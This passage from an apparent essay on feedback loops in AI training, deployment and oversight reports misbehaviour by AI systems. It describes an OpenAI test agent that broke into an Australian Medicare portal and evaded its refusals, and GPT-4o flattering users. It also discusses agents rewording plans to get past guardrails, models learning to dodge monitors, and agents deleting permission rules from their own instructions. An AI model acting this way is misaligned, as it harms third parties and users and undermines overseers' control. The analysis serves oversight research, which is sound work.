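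The share that the overseer detects may also change while the rule is in use. If higher caution sends more actions to the same few reviewers, they may get tired and miss more, so the recorded rate could stay at 5% while the true rate rises. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue among the ways human control fails.

### What delay does

A loop can fail because of delay even if every judgment is accurate. Suppose a committee reviews an agent's permissions once a month. Let e(t) be their distance from the right level in month t, positive if the permissions are too loose and negative if they are too tight. The committee tends to overreact, and changes the permissions by 1.5 times the deviation in its report. If the report is up to date,

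e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.5e(t) = −0.5e(t).

Each correction overshoots, but the deviation halves every month. If the report is a month old, the committee corrects for the previous month's deviation instead:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.5e(t−1).

In the table, permissions start 1 unit too loose, following a period with no deviation. The last column shows a committee that also uses an old report but corrects by only half the deviation.

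| Month | Up-to-date report, factor 1.5 | Month-old report, factor 1.5 | Month-old report, factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 3.63 | −0.13 |

With the old report and the large factor, the permissions are already too tight in month 2. But the committee's report covers month 1, when they were too loose, so the committee tightens them again. The swings grow by about 22% a month on average. People inside the organisation might think the committee keeps changing its mind, although it follows the same rule every time and its reports are accurate for the month they describe.

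The committee can get faster reports or make smaller corrections. In this model, the factor has to be below 2 with an up-to-date report, below 1 with a delay of one month, and below about 0.15 with a delay of ten months. With a long delay, the committee therefore has to choose between correcting slowly and overshooting. It could also keep a list of changes that its reports don't reflect yet and take them into account before tightening again.

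Smaller steps don't help if a single action does the damage. Manheim and Homewood call it a speed mismatch when harm occurs faster than the overseer can understand the situation and react. Carlucci and colleagues describe monitoring arrangements in which human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, though some developers give no figure. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in 30 minutes. The monitor's risk score may also arrive after a reviewer has approved the agent's code and merged it into the product.

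### The Medicare breach of June 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website, but the government did not learn of it until September. The agent's task, part of an internal test, was to find information about public spending on medicine, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

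The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that the information the agent opened included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

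The dates below are in Australian time. In the United States, the breach took place on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
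| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The evidence must therefore have been in its records for weeks before anyone judged it. OpenAI had logged the evidence but had no working process for using it to make corrections. In STPA terms, the feedback was missing or delayed.

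Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". This delay was closer to a procedural one, since OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which the agency's staff checked once a day, and they took almost 36 hours to notice it. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

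The government also had an oversight loop, which covered the portal. The portal controlled individual actions by refusing some of the agent's requests, but nobody in the government noticed when the agent got around this control. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

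By August it was too late to block the action, but both organisations could still correct other things. Services Australia began to fix the portal, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this monitoring enabled OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. If so, the correction made notification much faster but did not prevent a further breach.

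In November, the government accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, these include requiring AI companies to report such incidents immediately and creating a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. Until then, companies had decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Infobae notes that the announcement gave no deadlines and did not define when a model counts as out of control.

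A duty to report could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery of the breach and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

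## How the three loops share parts and affect one another

A developer can use the record of an agent's run to correct that agent, change the rules for other copies of it, or train a successor. The training, deployment and oversight loops often share data and judges in this way, so a change in one can affect the others. As a simple example, the DAgger algorithm needs all three loops while a learner trains and leaves only one in place afterwards.

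### DAgger, step by step

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to keep small errors from compounding when a program imitates an expert. In one of their tests, a program learned to steer a kart in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so a bad turn can send the kart over the edge. Five times a second, the program chose how far to steer from a small image of the game. The simplest version of the algorithm works like this:

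1. A human expert drives a lap, and the software stores each image together with the expert's steering.
2. Training fits a policy to these pairs.
3. The policy drives a lap by itself and sometimes drifts to places where the expert never went.
4. The expert labels each image from this lap with the correct steering for that situation.
5. The software adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and training fits a new policy to the whole collection.
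6. The cycle returns to step 3. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation runs.

The deployment loop runs in step 3, because the policy's steering determines the next image. The expert's labels in step 4 are a form of oversight, because they are judgments that lead to a correction. Step 5 closes the training loop, because the situations that the policy's steering led to become training data. The correction takes effect only after retraining, since the labels don't move the kart during the lap. If the kart is heading for the edge, the expert records the correct turn, but the kart still falls off.

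Each round used one lap, or about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. A program trained only on the expert's own laps did not improve when given more of them, because the laps were much alike and it learned little from them about recovering from mistakes.

Ross and colleagues found the same problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. When the learner trained only on the expert's runs, Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs never showed how to get away from one up close. DAgger added positions where Mario was up against an obstacle to the training data.

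In a third test, the learner read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for each letter to help with the next. It got 83.6% of characters right when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The previous guess supplied only 26 of the learner's 154 inputs, and the rest were pixels that its mistakes couldn't change. The gain from DAgger was probably modest because this weak deployment loop gave errors little chance to compound.

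### What DAgger's guarantee covers

Let T be the number of steps in a task. Let ε_N be the error rate of the single policy that best fits the data from all N rounds. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies has an error rate of at most ε_N plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. This holds for the situations that the policy reaches by itself, whereas plain imitation only controls the error in situations that the expert reaches. If each step costs between 0 and 1, it follows that

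policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + u T ε_N + a constant,

where u is Foster and colleagues' recoverability parameter, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 2 plus the constant. The compounding-error bound for plain imitation allows an extra cost of 1,000, which is every step in the task.

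But u can be as large as T, and then both bounds grow with the square of T, as in the worst case Rajaraman and colleagues describe.

The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT if each round supplies unlimited data. With only a few runs per round, the basic analysis requires the number of rounds to grow with the square of uT. The kart needed far fewer, completing a lap of about 1,000 steps after 15 rounds.

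The theorem doesn't guarantee that ε_N is small. In the Mario test, the expert had access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the image. If two situations look the same on the screen but call for different actions, the learner will get one of them wrong however many rounds it trains for. The guarantee is also relative to the expert's labels, so a policy that perfectly copies bad labels has an error rate of zero.

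When training ends, the expert stops providing labels and the weights stay fixed, so only the deployment loop remains. The policy can still steer back from the edge because it learned to do so from the expert's labels. But Ross and colleagues trained and tested the kart on the same track. If the track were slippery, the kart would get into new situations that the proof does not cover.

### How an intervention changes the training data

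DAgger also has a version in which the expert takes control at random moments while the learner is collecting data. In the Mario test, one schedule had the expert choose every action in the first round, half of them in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. With this schedule, Mario covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage, out of about 4,250, compared with 2,980 when the expert controlled only the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the occasional help freed Mario when he was stuck, so the learner collected more varied data instead of many copies of the same position.

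Learning was slower when the expert helped more. Under another schedule, the expert's share of the actions fell by only a tenth each round, so the expert still chose about one action in seven in the 20th round. Much of the data therefore came from situations the learner would not have reached alone, and performance was still improving when the experiment ended.

A reviewer who intervenes in an agent's work can affect its training in the same way. If the reviewer stops every session at the first mistake, the developer gets no examples of what the agent does next, and a successor trained on those sessions gets no practice at recovering. If the reviewer never intervenes, the logs may consist largely of the agent repeating one failed command, and some of its mistakes may do real damage. The developer can partly avoid this conflict by moving the agent to a sandbox after a mistake and letting it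 continue there, so that its later errors supply data without doing harm.

### One judgment with two uses

If a reviewer refuses a coding agent's request to delete a database table, the refusal stops that one action. The developer can later use the refusal in training to penalize the agent for proposing the deletion.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the same findings led to corrections to both a model and its monitoring. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI observed failures that its existing tests had missed and paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from these failures, worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sessions. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use.

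A judgment that is good enough for stopping an action may be poor training data. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, and refuses nine of the harmful ones and, to be safe, 50 harmless ones. This works fairly well for blocking harmful commands, because it stops 90% of them and causes 50 short delays. But if the developer turns each refusal into a training penalty, 50 of the 59 penalties, or about 85%, fall on harmless commands. The next version of the model may then avoid useful commands that resemble them, or ask for permission far too often.

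The developer has time to check the refusals before using them in training. The first reviewer, at the gate, has to decide within seconds, but a second reviewer can look at the 59 refusals the following week and remove most of the false alarms. The one harmful command that got through is harder to find because it is among the 941 that the first reviewer approved. If approval counts as a reward, training makes the model more likely to issue that command.

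A refusal also contains less information than a DAgger label. The expert in the kart test supplied the correct steering for each image, while a refusal only marks one command as wrong. If the reviewer refuses everything the agent proposes for a task, the refusals don't show which proposals were slightly better than others. The reviewer could add information by writing down the command the agent should have used.

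### Keeping the monitor's evidence out of the reward

Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. This matters particularly for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this text can reveal misbehaviour far better than monitoring actions and answers alone, but that researchers worry changes in training could make it less useful.

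OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders, which score a model's work during reinforcement learning, should not have access to the model's chain of thought. The guidelines also call for live monitoring, with alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run.

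The grader's score changes the weights, while the monitor's alert can stop the run. If only the monitor uses the chain of thought, training puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless to a grader. The monitor can still influence training indirectly, because a developer who learns from it that a model cheated may repair the task or the grader, which changes what later training rewards.

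The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour ("monitorability"), both during training and before deployment. These tests measure how well the monitor works as a sensor, which can't be determined by counting its alerts.

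### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how it used memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably helped make the model more sycophantic because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

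Giving more weight to a useful signal can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the scores stay the same but the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

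OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users who try the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive test results, and it released the update.

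The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault because they used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. If users reward flattery, a model trained partly on their ratings becomes more flattering, and the same kind of ratings then make the result look like an improvement. The training loop and the oversight loop shared a sensor, so its bias affected both. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence.

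| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to users |
| 25–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday the 27th that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| 28 April | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

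The training loop failed first, by turning a poor mixture of signals into new weights. The oversight loop then failed to stop the release, because OpenAI didn't take the testers' doubts seriously enough. The oversight loop worked after the release, when OpenAI saw how the model behaved in use and corrected it with a quick change to the instructions and a slower replacement of the weights.

Restoring the old version helped users but did not fix the training loop, and running the same training again would probably have produced a similar model. OpenAI therefore also promised to change its training and release process. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if the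 A/B tests looked good.

The deployment loop may have made the harm worse. A user gives a thumbs-up to one answer but may return for months, and each flattering answer can influence what the user asks next. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that memory did so broadly. These explanations all come from OpenAI, which did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

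### A toy system with all three loops

The following system is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of any real AI. A single number, the deviation, measures how far a running system is from where it should be. It starts at 1, and at each step

new deviation = (1.1 − k) × old deviation.

Without correction, the surroundings enlarge the deviation by 10% a step. The policy reduces this growth by k, so k measures how well the system corrects itself in the deployment loop. Retraining changes k by 0.1 per version. An overseer can't change k but can bring the deviation back down to 1.

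If k = 0, the deviation is 6.7 after 20 steps. If three rounds of good retraining raise k to 0.3, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.8, and after 20 steps it is 0.012. An overseer can also keep the untrained system under control by acting often enough. The deviation stays below 2.6 with a reset every 10 steps but reaches 17 with one every 30.

| Policy's correction, k | Growth factor without correction | Deviation after 20 steps, no overseer | Highest deviation, reset every 10 steps | Highest deviation, reset every 30 steps |
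|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.012 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 38 | 6.2 | 237 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 17 |

In the fourth row, the judge used in training has the wrong sign, so it scores larger deviations as better. One round of retraining from k = 0 then gives k = −0.1, and the deviation reaches 38 in 20 steps. To keep the deviation below 2.6, the overseer has to reset the system every five steps instead of every 10. A second round of training with the same judge would give k = −0.2 and require a reset every three steps.

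Frequent resets can also hide a problem from the developer. Suppose the developer retrains only when the deviation passes 5. Without an overseer, the deviation in the k = 0 version would pass 5 after 17 steps. With a reset every 10 steps, it never reaches 5, so the developer never retrains the system and k stays at zero. If the overseer later has more systems to watch and can reset this one only every 30 steps, the deviation reaches 17. The developer could detect the problem earlier by recording how fast the deviation grows between resets, which is 10% a step however often the overseer acts.

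In the last row, conditions have changed while the system is in use, and the surroundings enlarge the deviation by 40% a step instead of 10%. The policy still corrects by only 0.3, so a deviation of 1 grows to 6.7 in 20 steps, as it did for the untrained version under the old conditions. It will keep growing until someone retrains, resets or stops the system. One round of retraining would raise k to 0.4 and stop the growth, and a second would make the deviation shrink again.

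The change may take a while to show. If it comes after 20 good steps, when the deviation is down to 0.012, the deviation takes another 47 steps to get back to 1. An overseer who checks only the deviation's size would see a very small number for most of those 47 steps, even though the policy stopped correcting the deviation at the first one.

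## Robustness claims that fail when the loops are confused

Worley (2024), in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, argues for restricting closed-loop AI because it could improve itself without giving people a chance to intervene. The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In an open-loop system, the inputs do not depend on the outputs. In a closed-loop system, the outputs return as inputs.
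2. An open-loop system can't change its plans in response to results, so it can't make itself better at its task. Someone else has to improve it.
3. A closed-loop system can observe how well its actions work and change its behaviour, so it may be able to improve itself.
4. If people have to make the improvements, they get a chance to apply their own judgment about what matters.
5. The law should therefore restrict AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop.

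Steps 2 and 3 move from the deployment loop to the training loop. A system needs only a deployment loop to change its actions in response to results, but it can't get better at the task unless its policy changes. A thermostat changes the boiler's output in response to the room's temperature, but after ten winters it is no better at heating the house. Worley's example is a machine that detects that it is making too few paperclips and improves itself. A machine could also have a closed loop that makes it run faster whenever output drops, without ever getting better at making paperclips.

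Worley then introduces the oversight loop with a nuclear weapons example. A "dead hand" device, which launches missiles automatically, is potentially much more dangerous than a system that leaves the final decision to a person. That is a good reason to have a person approve a launch. But a dead hand device doesn't need to learn anything, so a rule against AI that modifies its own behaviour would allow it. The person in the nuclear example oversees one action, while the person in step 5 supervises training.

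The post ends with a broader proposal: a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. This would cover the dead hand device, but here "closed-loop" has come to mean roughly "without people". Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2022) used the term similarly, for technology good enough to fly a plane or drive a car.

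Worley anticipates some of these problems, conceding that no system is truly open-loop, that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and that a language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour through memory or context. Worley also concedes that people can improve an open-loop AI until it becomes dangerous. Worley guesses that the moratorium would make us perhaps 20% safer, but shows no calculation.

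The argument is strongest if it concerns only lasting changes to a policy. If an AI system can change its own policy or its successor's based on its own results, an error in the standard it uses can grow with every change. Requiring a person to approve each change gives them regular chances to notice the error. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it each time and the reviews are independent, the error has only a 2.8% chance of surviving ten reviews. That chance rises to 70% if the reviewer relies on the same evidence every time and so always misses what the first review missed. The reviewer therefore needs both evidence that doesn't come from the system's own standard and the power to refuse changes. The approval rule doesn't protect against a system that is dangerous without ever changing.

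### Feedback without an evaluation

Jordan Reynolds, in a comment on the post, objected to its definition. Reynolds considers a language model that reads its own output merely autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the next piece of text from the earlier ones. In Reynolds's view, the loop is closed only if the model also receives an evaluation of its output against some objective. Reynolds concludes that an AI could modify its behaviour without human-supervised training only if it had an objective to apply while running. The comment's example is a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that works much like model predictive control, in which a controller predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the one that best meets its objective.

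This stricter definition is close to the textbook one, which requires a measurement of the output. It is useful for separating loops that might correct an error from those that simply continue. It includes a coding agent that reads a failed test but not a model writing a story by itself. But an AI's behaviour can get worse without any evaluation, as happens in self-conditioning, so the looser definition is better for finding risks.

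Many agents now meet Reynolds's condition while their weights stay fixed. According to *The CASE Framework* (2026), research on guardrails (checks on what an agent may do) has converged on designs that return the check's feedback to the agent's planning context. These outperform filters that only allow or block an action. An agent that learns why a check rejected its plan can choose a safer one, though it may also find a wording that gets the same plan past the check.

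A system can also be open-loop or closed-loop depending on where one draws its boundary. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an agent as closed-loop and the language model inside it as open-loop. The model can correct itself only through the feedback path that the harness, the software around the model, provides.

Another commenter asked Worley whether a language model without memory is in effect open-loop. Worley answered that control theory treats the distinction as binary, but that some systems are more closed than others because more information returns to them and they make more use of it. Worley also thought that giving AI less feedback would make it marginally safer.

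The amount of feedback is a poor guide to safety. Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by showing the model less of its own error-filled history, while Serval got a model back to the right count by adding a reminder from a reliable source at every step.

In a second comment, Reynolds points out that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers limit the speed, direction and size of such a controller's adjustments, and Reynolds suggests that rules about human involvement should start from this experience. If a valve can open by at most 2% a minute, a controller with a faulty sensor needs 50 minutes to open it fully, which gives an operator time to notice. Such a limit is harder to set for a language model, because a one-word change to a command can delete a database.

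### Five inferences about robustness

Similar confusions between loops can make a system look more robust than it is. The table lists five examples. The third is close to published wording, and the other four are invented.

| Inference | What the evidence concerns | What the conclusion concerns | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trained on its own outputs, so it corrects itself in use | Training loop | Deployment loop | Constructed |
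| Its weights are frozen, so it can't drift | Absence of a training loop | Deployment loop | Constructed |
| People rated its answers, so it is under human oversight | Training loop | Oversight loop | Close to published wording |
| It passed closed-loop tests, so it withstands distribution shift | Deployment loop in the test | Deployment loop under other conditions | Constructed |
| Its monitor guarantees a violation rate, so harm is bounded | Oversight loop | Damage in the world | Constructed |

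### "It trained on its own outputs, so it corrects itself in use"

Suppose a developer trains a coding model by rewarding it for programs that pass a test suite. During training, the test suite finds mistakes and the training algorithm changes the weights in response. When a user runs the model, the weights stay fixed, and no test suite checks its programs unless someone connects one. Anyone who infers from the training loop that the deployed model will correct its own mistakes is assuming that it learned to find and fix them itself. If every attempt in training ended with the first program, the model never practised revising one that failed.

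A model's overall success rate can rise even if it gets no better at correcting its mistakes. Suppose the model solves 90% of tasks on its first try and repairs a fifth of its failures on a second try, for a total of 92%. After more training, it solves 95% on the first try but still repairs only a fifth of its failures, for a total of 96%. Someone who looked only at the totals might mistake this gain for better self-correction.

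Chat models usually get some training on their own scored answers, yet Serval cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. Taking a majority vote among several of a model's own answers may not help much either. Sinha and colleagues tried this on each turn, and it gave only a minimal improvement with Gemma3 12B, a mid-sized model.

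The inference is sometimes right. Thinking models largely avoid self-conditioning, and the kart trained with DAgger learned to steer back from the edge because it trained on its own mistakes. A defensible claim is that a model tends to recover from the kinds of mistakes it made in training if the training favoured recovery and the context shows that something has gone wrong.

### "Its weights are frozen, so it can't drift"

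Freezing the weights fixes the probability π(a | c) that the model takes action a in context c. How often it takes that action also depends on how often each context comes up:

P_t(a) = Σ P_t(c) π(a | c),

where the sum runs over all contexts and P_t(c) is the probability of context c at time t. The inference overlooks P_t(c), which the model's own actions can change.

Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting files 99% of the time when its log contains no earlier deletion without permission, but 80% of the time when it contains one. If 1% of logs contain such a deletion, the agent fails to ask about 1.2% of the time. If 50% of logs do, the failure rate rises to 10.5%, almost nine times as high, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Self-conditioning is a measured example of this effect.

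The software can change too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* treats each harness configuration as a different controller for the same model. A harness update that shortens the log could therefore change an agent's behaviour.

Frozen weights guarantee that a model run in the same way has the same probability of taking each action in the same context. A developer can therefore replay an incident. The developer can also undo drift that came through the context by clearing the context, though this does not restore deleted files.

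### "People rated its answers, so it is under human oversight"

The phrase "closed-loop supervisory signal" in Nosrati and colleagues is a reasonable description of RLHF, and they do not claim that it amounts to oversight of the finished model. But readers could easily take "supervisory" to mean that someone is supervising the model now.

In the debate about autonomous weapons, "in the loop" refers to human involvement when the weapon is used. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which argues for human control of military AI, cites a definition of "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons as robots that can select targets and use force without human input. If a human is "on the loop", an operator can override the robot. If a manufacturer trained a drone's targeting model on a million human ratings and then sent it out with no radio link, the drone would be out of the loop by this definition, however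 careful the raters were.

According to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), the engineering term originally required a person who could halt the system. The paper's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov's judgment could still affect what happened next, whereas a rater judges an earlier answer, often from an earlier version of the model, and usually has no way to stop the current one.

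The ratings show that people's judgments influenced the weights. To claim human oversight as well, a developer would have to say who sees the system's current behaviour, how soon they see it, and what they can stop or change.

### "It passed closed-loop tests, so it withstands distribution shift"

A closed-loop driving test covers one source of distribution shift, the planner's own actions. The inference treats it as a test of every source.

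The test may leave out ice. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road, but nearly 100 metres on ice with a seventh of the grip. At that speed, a planner that starts braking 30 metres from a stationary car passes every test on dry roads but crashes on ice. Its loop is still closed, and its sensors may correctly report that the car isn't slowing down enough, but the brakes can't slow it any faster.

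A planner that completes 220 randomly chosen routes without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.4%, even on routes of that kind, at the 95% confidence level. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of routes.

For language-model agents, the result of a closed-loop test also depends on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defines control lag as the number of steps between when an anomaly is detected and when a corrective signal reaches the policy. An agent that passed with a lag of one step might fail with a lag of five, because it would take four more actions before receiving the correction. A closed-loop test shows that a particular model and harness handled the consequences of their own actions under the tested conditions. A claim of robustness to other conditions, such as ice or a new harness, needs a test under those conditions.

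### "Its monitor guarantees a violation rate, so harm is bounded"

A limit on the violation rate does not limit the damage from a single violation. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and its monitor is guaranteed to keep violations to at most 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day. If 1,000 violations cost $10 each, the daily damage is $10,000. If one of them wipes a database worth $10 million, the damage is about $10 million at the same violation rate.

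A bound on harm has to allow for the violations that the monitor misses and for the most that one violation can cost:

total harm ≤ N α B/q,

where N is the number of actions, α is the highest recorded violation rate that the monitor allows, B is the most that one violation can cost, and q is the smallest share of violations that the monitor records. It also assumes that every harmful action counts as a violation. With a million actions, α = 0.1%, B = $100 and q = 0.5, the harm is at most $200,000. Nobody can calculate the bound without B and q.

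A developer can set B by restricting what the agent can do, for example by capping each payment at $100 or giving the agent only a copy of the database. The permissions are therefore as important as the monitor. To estimate q, the developer would have to run tests with planted violations and repeat them whenever the model changes, since a new model may break the rules in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

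### Memory, continual learning and self-edited instructions

Some systems are hard to assign to one loop. A coding assistant might save a note that a certain test is unreliable and read it at the start of every later session. If the note is wrong, the assistant may ignore a real failure for months. Its weights don't change, so this is a slow deployment loop, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* likewise counts persistent memory as part of the agent's state. To a user, the effect looks much like retraining, but a person can correct it by reading and deleting the note, which is much easier than removing one learned habit from the weights.

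The definition of the training loop mentions only the model's weights, which makes it too narrow for some agents. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and trains a separate program to choose what goes in the model's context. The program uses reinforcement learning and bandit methods, which try several options and increasingly choose the ones that worked. The results change the harness's policy, so someone who checked only the model's weights would wrongly conclude that nothing was learning. It makes sense to call this a training loop too, provided one says which component is learning.

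With continual learning, a model's weights change while it is in service. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that helps manage computing resources. The model writes one configuration for each goal it receives, and a fast, deterministic controller then makes the individual decisions. The model's feedback is the measured outcome of a whole run, and these outcomes accumulate as training examples. According to the paper, placing the model directly in the fast loop would slow the system's reactions, because it would have to wait for the model's answers.

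Both loops run during service in this design, but at different speeds, so one can still test the controller's behavior under a given configuration. If the weights changed after every action, a test result would describe a model that no longer existed by the next action. The two loops would still be separate, but nobody could evaluate one while treating the other as fixed.

The three loops are hardest to separate in agents that edit their own instructions. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* lists two recent projects of this kind. Meta-Harness searches for better harness code, and HyperAgents changes the code of both the agent and its harness. Suppose such an agent deletes the line "ask before deleting files" from its instructions. The edit is an action with consequences in the current session, but it also changes the agent's policy in later sessions and removes the overseer's chance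 to refuse a deletion.

So the three names no longer classify such systems, but they still help to list what one edit affects. They also suggest a safeguard, keeping the permission rules where the agent can't write. Worley's proposal, in its strongest form, would require approval for edits like this one and arguably for saved notes too. An agent that saves 200 notes a day would then need 200 approvals a day, and the reviewer would probably stop reading the notes carefully.

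### Perrier's case for formal control theory

Separate names for these loops can be useful even if the same mathematics applies to all of them. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier thinks too much of this research consists of observations about specific models that are hard to generalise, and that the field lacks a shared map of where each safeguard acts. The paper proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware at the bottom to governance at the top. Training is layer 5, the model's outputs are layer 6, and rewards and preferences belong to layer 8.

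The best argument for a joint analysis is that two loops can each be stable and still be unstable together. Suppose x is a deviation in an agent's behaviour and w is an error in its policy, which the developer updates at every step:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.3 w(t)

w(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) + 0.8 w(t).

If w stays at zero, x shrinks by 20% a step, and w shrinks at the same rate if x stays at zero. But if both start at 1, both grow by 10% a step. Two teams that each tested one loop with the other held fixed would both report that their loop was stable.

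Perrier gives a toy model that joins layers 5 and 6:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t).

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the training update, y is a measured score such as toxicity, c describes how much each weight affects the score, and ξ and v are random noise. To keep y close to a target, the standard solution uses a Kalman filter to estimate the weights from the noisy scores and a control rule to choose the update from that estimate. Perrier notes that designing the filter and the rule separately still gives the best expected performance for the combined system.

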